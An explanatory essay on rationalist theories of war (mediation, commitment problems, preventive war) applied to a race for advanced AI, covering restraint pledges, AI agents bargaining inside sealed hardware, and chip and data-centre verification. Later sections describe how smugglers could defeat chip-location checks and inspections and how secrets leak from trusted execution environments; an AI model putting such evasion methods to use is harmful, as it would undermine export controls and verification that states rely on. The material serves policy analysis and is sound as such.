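An arbitrator who could enforce decisions would give the strong side 0.75 against a weak one. A strong side free to refuse would reject this, since it could get 0.8 by fighting. The mediator cannot impose 0.75, but it can mix proposals of 0.8 and 0.5 so that the strong side gets 0.75 on average. The risk of war is 33% in both cases, and Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator is as good as an arbitrator throughout their model. This is encouraging for disputes between great powers, where no one could enforce an arbitrator's decision.

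Mediation does not always help, though. If each side in the example is strong with probability one half, the risk of war is 50% with either the best mediator or direct talks. Mediation does better than direct talks when war is very costly or when the chance that a side is strong is neither too high nor too low. Fey and Ramsay found that mediation had no advantage over direct talks in a model where the private information was about costs.

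The mediator must also be willing to quit. When both sides claim to be strong, the mediator will be tempted to keep looking for a settlement, because quitting means war. But if the sides expect the mediator to give in to this temptation, weak ones can safely exaggerate their strength. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting does no better than direct talks, and they present evidence that mediators and disputants often recognise the value of this commitment. This kind of mediation is not a peaceful mechanism in the strict sense, because it relies on some risk of war to deter the sides from exaggerating.

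Governments accept mediators voluntarily. Mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those between 1990 and 2001, according to figures from Wilkenfeld and colleagues that Hörner and colleagues cite. Mediators have commonly met privately with each side since Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy in the Middle East in the 1970s. The participation figures are good evidence that parties will adopt mediation, but not that it prevents wars. Mediators do not enter crises at random, so a simple comparison of crises with and without them could mislead in either direction.

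### Copies that inspect each other and forget

AI systems might be able to combine verifiable disclosure with the confidentiality of mediation. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that two AI agents could each place a copy of itself in the same secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report to the original agents only what the commitment devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything that the other agent's device had blocked from disclosure, the box would delete its contents. The box would not have to make any strategic decisions, because the agents and their copies would make them all.

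In the worked example, A's copy could confirm that B was strong without A ever learning where the weak point was. B wouldn't have to rely on A's promise not to exploit the information, because A would be unable to do so. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses theoretically what happens in various games if a player can commit to forget. In its war example, each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons, and the generals negotiate using what they saw and then forget it. Human generals can't forget on command, but an AI system could, provided nobody had kept a hidden copy of its memory.

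An AI model could also act as the mediator. In principle, both sides could inspect its instructions in advance, including the rule for when to quit, and delete its memory afterwards. That might make its commitment to quit more believable than a diplomat's. But each side would need to be sure that the model had no hidden bias and that nobody else could read what that side told it. Rival governments may struggle to find a model they both trust, particularly if companies in one country build the best ones.

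The hardware for such schemes already exists in some form. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. It can also issue an attestation, a cryptographic certificate showing which program it is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such an environment for negotiations between an inventor and an investor. The investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. Each side therefore sends an AI agent into the sealed environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the investor gets the idea and the inventor gets the money; otherwise, the system deletes everything.

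In their model, an inventor without this protection reveals nothing. If an idea is worth 1 with investment and 0.4 to the inventor alone, the agents split the gain of 0.6 equally, so the inventor gets 0.7 and the investor 0.3.

The same arrangement would be harder to use between states. A computer that can release a payment automatically cannot hand over territory or stop an army from marching, so the settlement would still need some other form of enforcement. Researchers have also demonstrated several ways to extract secrets from these environments. Stephenson and colleagues would divide the secret among several hardware providers so that no single provider could steal it. Even then, the secret is safe only if its value is below a threshold that depends on the providers' chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. The location of a nuclear power's weak point could easily be worth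 more than any penalty a hardware company could pay.

### Whether current models use the protection

An AI agent inside a sealed environment can tell that it is there only from evidence in its input. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten language models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering questions from an investor's agent. Another model scored how much of the invention the inventor's agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The experiment covered ten inventions and 2,000 runs.

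The models' average score was 0.30 when the researchers told them that the environment was not secure, 0.45 when the researchers only claimed that it was secure, and 0.47 when a software check also confirmed the claim. When the check failed, the score fell to 0.09. All ten models revealed less after a failed check than after the claim alone.

The models therefore reacted well to danger but made poor use of evidence of safety. A passed check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.57 to 0.16. Scores also rose on average after an unsupported claim, which is worrying because a dishonest counterpart could make the same claim. The two sharpest falls after a passed check came from older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so this fault may not last.

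The experiment simulated both the sealed environment and the check, and it treated greater disclosure as a sign of greater confidence, although a model might have had other reasons for holding back. Bottazzi and Park also report an earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray them. The researchers expected AI players to cooperate more if failed negotiations left no trace, but the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models did not recognise the protection, though the trial did not establish this. They also prototyped an app to compare people's private profiles for compatibility, but the profiles varied too much to score reliably.

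### When an informed adviser does harm

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI adviser can leave the side it serves worse off even if it knows the truth, shares that side's goals and can prove what it says.

In one of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The payoffs depend on the attacker's choice and the defender's type:

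| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender gets 0, attacker gets −2 | Defender gets −10, attacker gets 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender gets 2, attacker gets 1 | Each gets 2 |
| No attack | Defender gets 3, attacker gets 2 | Defender gets 3, attacker gets 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker cannot tell whether the defender is strong or weak, so it does best with a minor attack. The defender gets 2 in either case.

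Adding an adviser that can publicly prove the defender's type lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. If the defender is strong, the adviser reveals this and the attacker stays away, which gives the defender 3. If the adviser is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which gives the defender −10. This is the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom would predict.

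Private advice can also harm the party that receives it. In another game, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is disastrous, so without advice the defender declines, and the attacker's best response leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. With an adviser, the defender always guesses correctly, but the attacker expects this and switches to a different move, which reduces the defender's payoff to 2.

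Mattsson and colleagues constructed these games to prove that such harm is possible, so they don't show how common it is. The harm also depends on the attacker knowing about the adviser. It disappears if the adviser can commit in advance to reveal nothing and the attacker believes the commitment, but a strong defender would always be tempted to break it.

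## How shifting power undermines a peaceful settlement

Two sides that know everything about each other can still go to war if one is about to become much stronger. The declining side cannot rely on the rising side's promise of restraint, and neither disclosure nor mediation would solve this commitment problem. Fearon uses it to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before losing its advantage.

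### A war without secrets

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, with B making the offers. A's chance of winning a war is 0.8 today, and both sides know it will fall to 0.3 tomorrow. A war today decides who gets both prizes and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in each period.

If A fights today, it expects 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total. If A waits, a war tomorrow will be worth only 0.2 to it, so B will offer 0.2 and A will accept. Even if B also gives A the whole of today's prize, worth 1, A's total is only 1.2, so A attacks today.

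B expects only 0.2 from the war. It would get 0.6 if it gave A all of today's prize and 0.4 tomorrow, and A would get 1.4, as much as from war. But A doesn't believe a promise of 0.4, because both sides can see today that B will be able to offer only 0.2 tomorrow and that A will have to take it.

As Fearon puts it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. That is A's motive, rather than fear of being attacked, since nobody attacks it tomorrow in this example. Fearon reads the war over Kuwait in the same way. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over the price of oil.

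The two sides also agree exactly on the current and future odds. A would have settled if it had not known that its chances were about to fall, so better intelligence can cause this kind of war.

Fearon mentions two ways to avoid war. A could commit to fight tomorrow unless it gets an acceptable share, say 0.4. B would then gain nothing by offering less, because a war tomorrow would give B only 0.6. Alternatively, B could limit its own growth. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, A could expect 0.4 tomorrow, and B could keep the peace by giving up today's prize. B would end up with 0.6 instead of 0.2, so it gains by staying weaker, provided it can convince A that it will do so. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains.

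### How large and how fast the shift must be

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derived a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Suppose the rising side could secure more by fighting one period later than by fighting now. If the increase is larger than everything the two sides would save by avoiding war, no promise the rising side could credibly make is enough to keep its rival from going to war.

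The worked case is on this boundary. B could secure 0.2 by fighting today and 0.6 by fighting tomorrow, and this increase of 0.4 equals the total that a war today would destroy. The war therefore also depends on B making tomorrow's offer. If A made it, A could keep 0.4, and peace would be worth as much to A as war. If A's chance of winning fell below 0.3, A and B would fight no matter who made the offers. If it fell to between 0.3 and 0.5, they would fight only if B made them.

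The condition for war is simpler when the sides keep dividing prizes indefinitely, care about the distant future almost as much as the present, and face a single permanent shift in power. If war would destroy a fifth of all future value, Powell's formula implies that they fight when each side's chance of winning is about to shift by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to make them fight.

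These figures assume that the damage lasts. In Fearon's version, a war does its damage only once, while the loss of bargaining power is permanent, so a much smaller shift is enough to cause a war. Suppose a state values each year's prize at 90% of the previous year's, and a war would do it damage worth one full year's prize. By Fearon's formula, it would attack if its chance of winning were about to fall from 80% to 76%.

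The speed of the shift also matters, because the rising side can compensate its rival only with what exists today. Suppose A and B divide three prizes instead of two. If A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after the first period, war is worth 2.1 to A and peace is worth at most 1.4. If it falls to 0.65 in the second period and reaches 0.3 only in the third, A will still be strong enough in the second period to insist on a total of 1.1 from the last two prizes. With all of the first prize as well, A gets 2.1 from peace, which is just enough to prevent the war.

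### The advantage of striking first

A preventive war requires an expected change in power, but a first-strike advantage can cause a war even if both sides expect the balance of power to stay the same. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

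Suppose A and B are equally strong and fighting costs each of them 0.1 of the prize's value, but whichever attacks first wins 65% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 0.55 to either side. No division of the prize gives both sides 0.55, so at least one of them always gains by attacking. Yet each would prefer an equal split to a war that either side is equally likely to start, which is worth only 0.4 to each. In general, no settlement is stable when the difference between a side's odds of winning as attacker and as defender exceeds the two sides' combined costs.

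Powell sees the same mechanism in first-strike advantages as in preventive war. A side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power toward the opponent.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, European leaders with extreme views about the benefits of attacking first did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever the terms of a settlement. After all, they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that the advantage narrows the range of stable settlements, which makes other problems worse. If the attacker in the example won 55% of the time, the range would run from 0.45 to 0.55 instead of 0.4 to 0.6.

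A settlement can also shift power if the prize is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered vital to the defence of Leningrad. A main reason was that it did not trust him to stop there. Fearon later found that such disputes need not end in war if the sides can divide the prize finely enough, because each small concession then changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Fighting requires a sudden jump in power, such as from the loss of a mountain pass. Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large if war does lasting damage.

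Powell also describes a reason for war that involves no shift in power. Deterring an enemy forever may cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country might have a duty to consider starting the war at the best moment. In Powell's model, if the two sides together spent 30% of their resources every year on deterrence and a war would permanently destroy 20%, at least one side would prefer to fight. An endless and expensive AI race could create a similar temptation to fight.

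### Laboratory tests

In *Preventive wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2023) had people play a game much like the worked case. A rising power makes an offer in each of two stages, and a declining power accepts it or fights. Between the stages, the odds shift towards the rising power. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself, as the theory predicts. High fighting costs almost eliminated these wars, but only if the rising power also made a large enough first offer. Likewise, in the worked case, if fighting cost each side 0.3 per period, war would be worth 1 to A, and B could prevent it only by handing over all of today's prize.

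Abbink and colleagues also found that communication made preventive wars less likely, although it should make no difference in the worked case. Perhaps people feel more bound by their promises than the model assumes, or expect others to feel that way. Counting on the same effect between governments would be risky.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) compared the effects of commitment problems and private information on conflict. The commitment problem made conflict much more common. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference.

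A longer future can give a declining side more reason to fight now, because it would have to live with its weakness for longer. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested a model that makes this prediction, and its experiments supported it. In the worked case, adding a third period in which A stays weak raises the gap between war and peace from 0.2 to 0.7. The usual expectation is that a longer future makes cooperation easier, since each side has more to lose by cheating. Abbink and colleagues found that repeated interaction reduced preventive wars. The results probably differ because players in Abbink's experiment could build up trust over several games, while a state that loses a war over its survival has no later chance to do so.

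These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism affects how people behave when the rules match the model. They are weaker evidence about real wars, because the players risk only small sums and the experimenter tells them exactly how the odds will change.

Some of the same researchers are now studying a dilemma like the one over selling advanced chips to a rival. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Dong and Huang, 2026) describes an experiment in which economic integration makes both sides richer but speeds up the shift in power, which the declining side can slow with sanctions.

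### Evidence from past wars

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon cites this as a sign that preventive motives matter more in practice than first-strike advantages, but his account of 1914 is more cautious. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself. He also notes Jack Levy's argument that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause war.

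Powell argues that private information explains some wars badly. If Britain had fought Hitler only because it was unsure of his aims, it should have become more willing to settle as it learned more. Instead, after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way. Fearon observes that after a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

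This evidence suggests that commitment problems contribute to many wars, but it does not show how often a shift in power leads to war. Historians who study only wars will find preventive motives, but they won't count the rising powers that nobody attacked. Eisenhower, for example, considered a preventive war but did not start one. Fearon explains why some disputes end in war and others don't by pointing to factors that vary between them, such as the size of the shift in power and the cost of fighting.

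### A race for advanced AI

A race for advanced AI could shift power further and faster than economic growth normally does. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a scenario in which the United States is the first country, by a wide margin, to develop AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. A small initial lead might grow, because better AI would help build even better AI. Some writers think the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely.

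Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible. To be safe from nuclear retaliation, for example, the leader would have to meet several demanding technical conditions. But a rival that believed it was in danger might attack even if it was wrong. A private company's progress could be enough to cause alarm. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

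The rival's fear depends on three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Doubt about any of them makes peace easier. In the worked case, suppose A will get nothing tomorrow if all three are true, and its odds will stay at 0.8 if any is false. If A considers each belief 80% likely, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all three are true is 51%. Tomorrow is then worth 0.34 to A on average, and even giving A all of today's prize would not prevent war. If A considers each 70% likely, the probability falls to 34% and B can keep the peace, but it must give A 94% of today's prize.

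A modest change in beliefs can therefore determine whether there is war or peace. The example also shows how much the leader might have to concede before it gained anything from its lead. It is hard to imagine a government doing this if it expected to win a race.

Taiwan makes the problem worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so control of the island would bring technological power as well as territory. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. They also warn that AI might be able to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would increase the advantage of striking first. Even if unfounded, such fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis. People and increasingly powerful AI systems could come to fear each other in a similar way.

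### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that feared a rival's lead might sabotage the rival's AI projects instead of going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this threat as a deterrent. If the leader expects its rivals to disable any project that would let it dominate them, it has little reason to start one. In terms of the model, the threat prevents the shift in power without being carried out.

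The threat works only if sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose today's settlement gives A 0.7. Sabotage that was certain to keep A's odds at 0.8 would raise what A gets tomorrow from 0.2 to 0.7, so A would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to carry it out. If sabotage had only a one in five chance of success, A would accept a loss of no more than 0.1, and the expected loss from retaliation could easily be larger.

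Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and point to conflicting views in the replies to the proposal. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in one reply that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Bombing data centres might do more damage, but the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that appears harmless.

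Deterrence also requires each side to notice a dangerous project in time and to show that it is not running one itself. Both are difficult when outsiders cannot easily tell which algorithms a data centre runs. A state might sabotage a harmless project by mistake, or miss a dangerous one until it is too late. The threat of sabotage could also encourage developers to hide their work, which would make both errors more likely.

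### Reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war

Patell and Guest note that researchers differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. They place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

One reason leaders might not start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence is that they may not believe it is possible. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, since they have no experience of it. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. But leaders could change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins at AI wins, and they think a preventive attack would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

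Nuclear weapons are probably a stronger safeguard. If a war would permanently destroy half of everything the two sides could divide, no shift in power would meet Powell's condition. This protection weakens if leaders believe they would lose everything if they lost the race. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage.

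The shift in power may also be smaller than people fear. In a more recent essay, which Rendall and colleagues discuss, Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. If rivals shared these views, they would have much less reason to attack.

### What the model cannot yet tell us about AI

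Applying Powell's condition to AI requires estimates of how far the leader's chance of winning a war would rise, how quickly it would rise, and how much a war would destroy. Nobody has good figures for any of these. Past arms races are a poor guide to the first two, because no state has ever had the kind of AI that would cause the shift. Applying the condition to a preventive attack also requires an estimate of the attack's chance of success today, which depends partly on whether the rival has hidden copies of its models or spare data centres.

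It is also unclear what the leader could offer in the meantime. In the bargaining model, B can hand over all of today's prize, but an AI leader's most valuable concessions might be chips or access to its AI models, which would themselves change the balance of power. Sharing these gradually would probably be safer than handing over a complete AI model at once, just as small transfers of territory are safer than giving up a mountain pass.

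Finally, nobody knows how long a lead would last. Patell and Guest suggest that rivals who expect to catch up need reassurance only until they do, which makes peace easier to maintain. However, a leader that expects its rivals to catch up may be tempted to attack while it is still ahead.

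## Making promises of restraint credible between states and companies

A country pulling ahead in AI may sincerely promise not to abuse its lead, but its rivals have to decide whether to believe the promise before they can see how the country uses its power. The promise can reassure them only if they can see that it changes what the country could do later or what it would gain by breaking the promise. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others the same picture of your future behaviour that you have. One of its examples is a driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel in view of the other driver; doing so unseen would only make a crash more likely.

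Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. They leave aside other ways to avoid war, such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities between countries or not building superintelligence at all. They argue that the purpose of restraint is to spare the United States a very damaging war, though some Americans might see it as a gift to adversaries. They note that at points during the Cold War, the United States structured its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the capacity to win a nuclear war.

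### Why an expensive gesture may prove nothing

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between a leader in AI and a rival that can't tell whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. The leader makes a gesture or a pledge, and the rival then decides whether to attack before the leader gains a decisive advantage. The rival would rather fight early than be dominated. If it holds back, an aggressive leader can benefit from using the advantage against it, while a restrained leader has nothing to gain from doing so.

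Suppose a war would leave the leader 0.2 worse off, and dominating the rival would be worth 1 to an aggressive leader. To avoid the war, a restrained leader would spend up to 0.2 purely to show goodwill. An aggressive leader would spend up to 1.2, because avoiding war now also lets it dominate later. The rival therefore learns nothing from the spending. This is the reverse of mobilising an army to prove resolve, because here the state with bad intentions has more reason to spend.

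A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise, known as tying hands, is more useful. If the penalty is at least 1, even an aggressive leader does best to leave its advantage unused. The rival still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to. The exception is when an aggressive leader prefers an early war to leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might later catch up. If the penalty is large enough, such a leader will refuse to make the pledge, which reveals that it is aggressive.

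However, the penalty must still hurt the leader once it is dominant. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need to deal with them. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest think breaking a promise would still have some downside, since a country might prefer outgrowing its rivals peacefully to ruling them as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make a pledge credible by itself.

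A leader's intentions can also change, so unless the penalty would restrain even an aggressive leader, the rival has to consider the chance that a restrained one will turn aggressive. In the model, the rival refrains from attacking only if this chance is no greater than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from domination. If war would do a fifth as much harm as domination, a 21% chance is enough to make the rival attack. An American president can't remove this doubt by being trustworthy, because a successor may be in office when the United States gains the advantage.

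### Laws, officials and rules for AI models

The United States could start on several measures without a major technical breakthrough. Patell and Guest think that each would probably not be enough alone, but that several together might reassure a rival.

| Measure | What it would tie down | What a rival could check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Very little, though it gives repeated evidence of American aims | Whether officials' statements stay consistent | Private assurances cost nothing to break |
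| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Who makes the decision | The officials' public careers | They may leave office, or change once they have more power |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into AI models' specifications | What the models will help with | The published specification | Training may not work, or someone may reverse it |
| Government rules for using AI | Who can use models without those safeguards | Public procedures and any published audits | A later government may change the rules |
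| Closer oversight of secret weapons programmes | How much the executive can hide from Congress | The oversight rules, but not the programmes | Announcing new rules may suggest that new weapons exist |
| Stronger war powers for Congress | The president's freedom to strike first | The text of the law | Exceptions for short or covert operations |
| Chips that limit what an AI system can do | The system's dangerous capabilities | The chips, with suitable technology | The technology may take years, and ordinary research can still lead to weapons |

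A model specification sets out how a developer wants an AI model to behave. A developer could easily add a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and anybody could read it. But developers cannot yet make models follow their specifications reliably, and someone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. A rival would therefore need to check both that the original model keeps the promise and that nobody has altered it since.

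If all American AI systems reliably refused to help dominate other countries, the United States would have what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which removes an option instead of making it less attractive. Such a guarantee would also need to cover weapons that came out of apparently harmless research, and every later AI system the current ones helped build. A system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. But making its behaviour that hard to change would also make mistakes hard to correct, and someone could use the same technique to lock in much worse principles.

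The effect of the legal measures depends on how they are drafted. For example, a 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside this definition because it might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The rules on covert action also let a president limit notice to eight senior members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. Congress could close these gaps, which would at least make it harder for one person to launch such a strike in secret.

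### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative devices. The simplest is a deposit, or escrow, in which the United States would give a third party something valuable that it would lose if it broke its promise. Computer chips are a promising choice because the United States could keep them in another country indefinitely and still use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. If the deposit were money, the United States could wait until it was repaid and attack the next day.

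The deposit would have to be very large. In the earlier example, the chips would need to be worth at least 1 to deter an aggressive leader, or at least 2 if the leader had an even chance of recapturing them. The deposit's value might also collapse if AI made chips abundant. Patell and Guest suggest historical artefacts as one alternative, since economic growth would not produce more originals. It may also be hard to find a host that will act on a real violation but won't invent one to keep the chips.

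An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. To trust this restraint, rivals would need to know that the restriction was real, that nobody could remove it, and that the United States had no large unrestricted arsenal elsewhere. The weapon's owner would also have reason to fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy would have reason to hide a real attack to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace would be easier to make reliable, because it only has to detect its own location. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these constrain individual officers, not the government that owns the weapons.

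The third device is automatic degradation, in which a first strike by the United States would trigger the destruction or shutdown of some of its own key assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar feature, since a complaint by one party would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. But a sanctions vote takes time, whereas a machine that cuts off military computers might act within seconds on false evidence, which a rival could try to forge. If the United States kept the power to override the system, the rival would have less reason to trust the system.

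Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such devices today, and they don't think it obviously should. Like the milder measures, the devices would not prevent the United States from secretly building new AI systems or weapons outside the arrangement, so a promise about the known systems is worth little unless rivals can rule out secret ones.

### How much reassurance would be enough

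In the hardest case, a rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Patell and Guest think it would be difficult to make promises of restraint credible in this case, though perhaps possible with a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are much more optimistic about cases where the rival is uncertain.

In the worked case of shifting power, the declining side prefers peace if the leader hands over all of today's prize and seems unlikely enough to abuse its future advantage. If the declining side thinks the advantage is 80% likely to be possible and, if so, 80% likely to arrive, it will accept up to a 67% chance of abuse. If it is certain the advantage will arrive, it will accept no more than 43%. This suggests that restraint measures don't have to make the leader look harmless, but they must reduce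 the perceived risk of abuse much further when rivals are sure the leader will succeed.

A promise not to threaten a rival's survival may still leave the rival with a bad bargain. In the worked case, the declining side attacks to avoid such a bargain, so even perfect restraint in Patell and Guest's sense would not prevent the war. The leader would also have to promise a share of the gains.

### What outsiders can see of chips and data centres

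Verification addresses part of the problem by letting rivals check what a country has built and how it is being used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into monitoring declared data centres, making sure that new chips go to them, and finding hidden ones.

They expect that inspectors with continuous access could control declared data centres, if necessary by shutting one down completely as a last resort. They also consider it feasible to track new chips. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Tracking chips from these few factories is much easier than finding chips that have already left them.

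Using public information, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the data centres for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after such a search, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster.

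Satellites can usually find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 or more H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), because one that size needs about 10 megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program recognised every data centre above this size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, satellites can't rule out even a site with 100,000 H100s, though one that large would be difficult to conceal.

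Whether this is good enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap training runs, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ computing operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach the lowest limit in a month but would need about 80 years to reach the highest. The site that satellites miss could therefore easily break the strictest agreement but could hardly break the most permissive one. But better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model requires, so a limit that is easy to enforce now may not stay useful for long.

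### Checking where a chip is

Governments are closer to having working tools for locating chips than for other kinds of verification, because the United States wants to know whether the chips it exports reach China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be ready within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. The chip signs its reply with a unique cryptographic key, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

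Researchers have built a rudimentary version of this location check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing one. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Smugglers could delay replies to obscure a chip's position, use unusually fast connections to make it look closer to a server than it is, or take over one of the servers. The method also can't find a chip sitting unused in a warehouse, because the chip has to be running to reply.

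People can stage physical inspections, even though these seem more direct. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and look for tampered labels. They also suggest ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in another country would probably not arrive in time.

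These methods could help police a future treaty, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, but so far they mainly let a seller check on its customers. They give China no information about what American companies do with chips at home, which is what China would most need to know to believe an American promise of restraint.

### What inspection gives away

A government might refuse to admit inspectors even if it was keeping its promise. Inspectors could see customers' private data or learn how the country's companies train their models, which would help a rival catch up. A register of chip locations would also give a rival a list of targets for sabotage. The same problem can stop a strong state from proving its strength, because the proof would reveal its weak points.

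*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a data centre without revealing its contents. A device on every connection to the outside world would compute a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would get the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The inspectors could later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which a secure facility would examine without showing it to them. The operator couldn't substitute innocent data, because the hash wouldn't match.

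The design also protects the operator, which could use simple optical splitters to see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that they received only hashes. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with, whereas the sealed environments proposed for AI go-betweens do need trusted hardware.

Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. With 3,200 random checks, they would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, but only about a 27% chance if the operator misreported one in ten thousand. Small-scale cheating would therefore remain attractive if a few records could carry valuable results.

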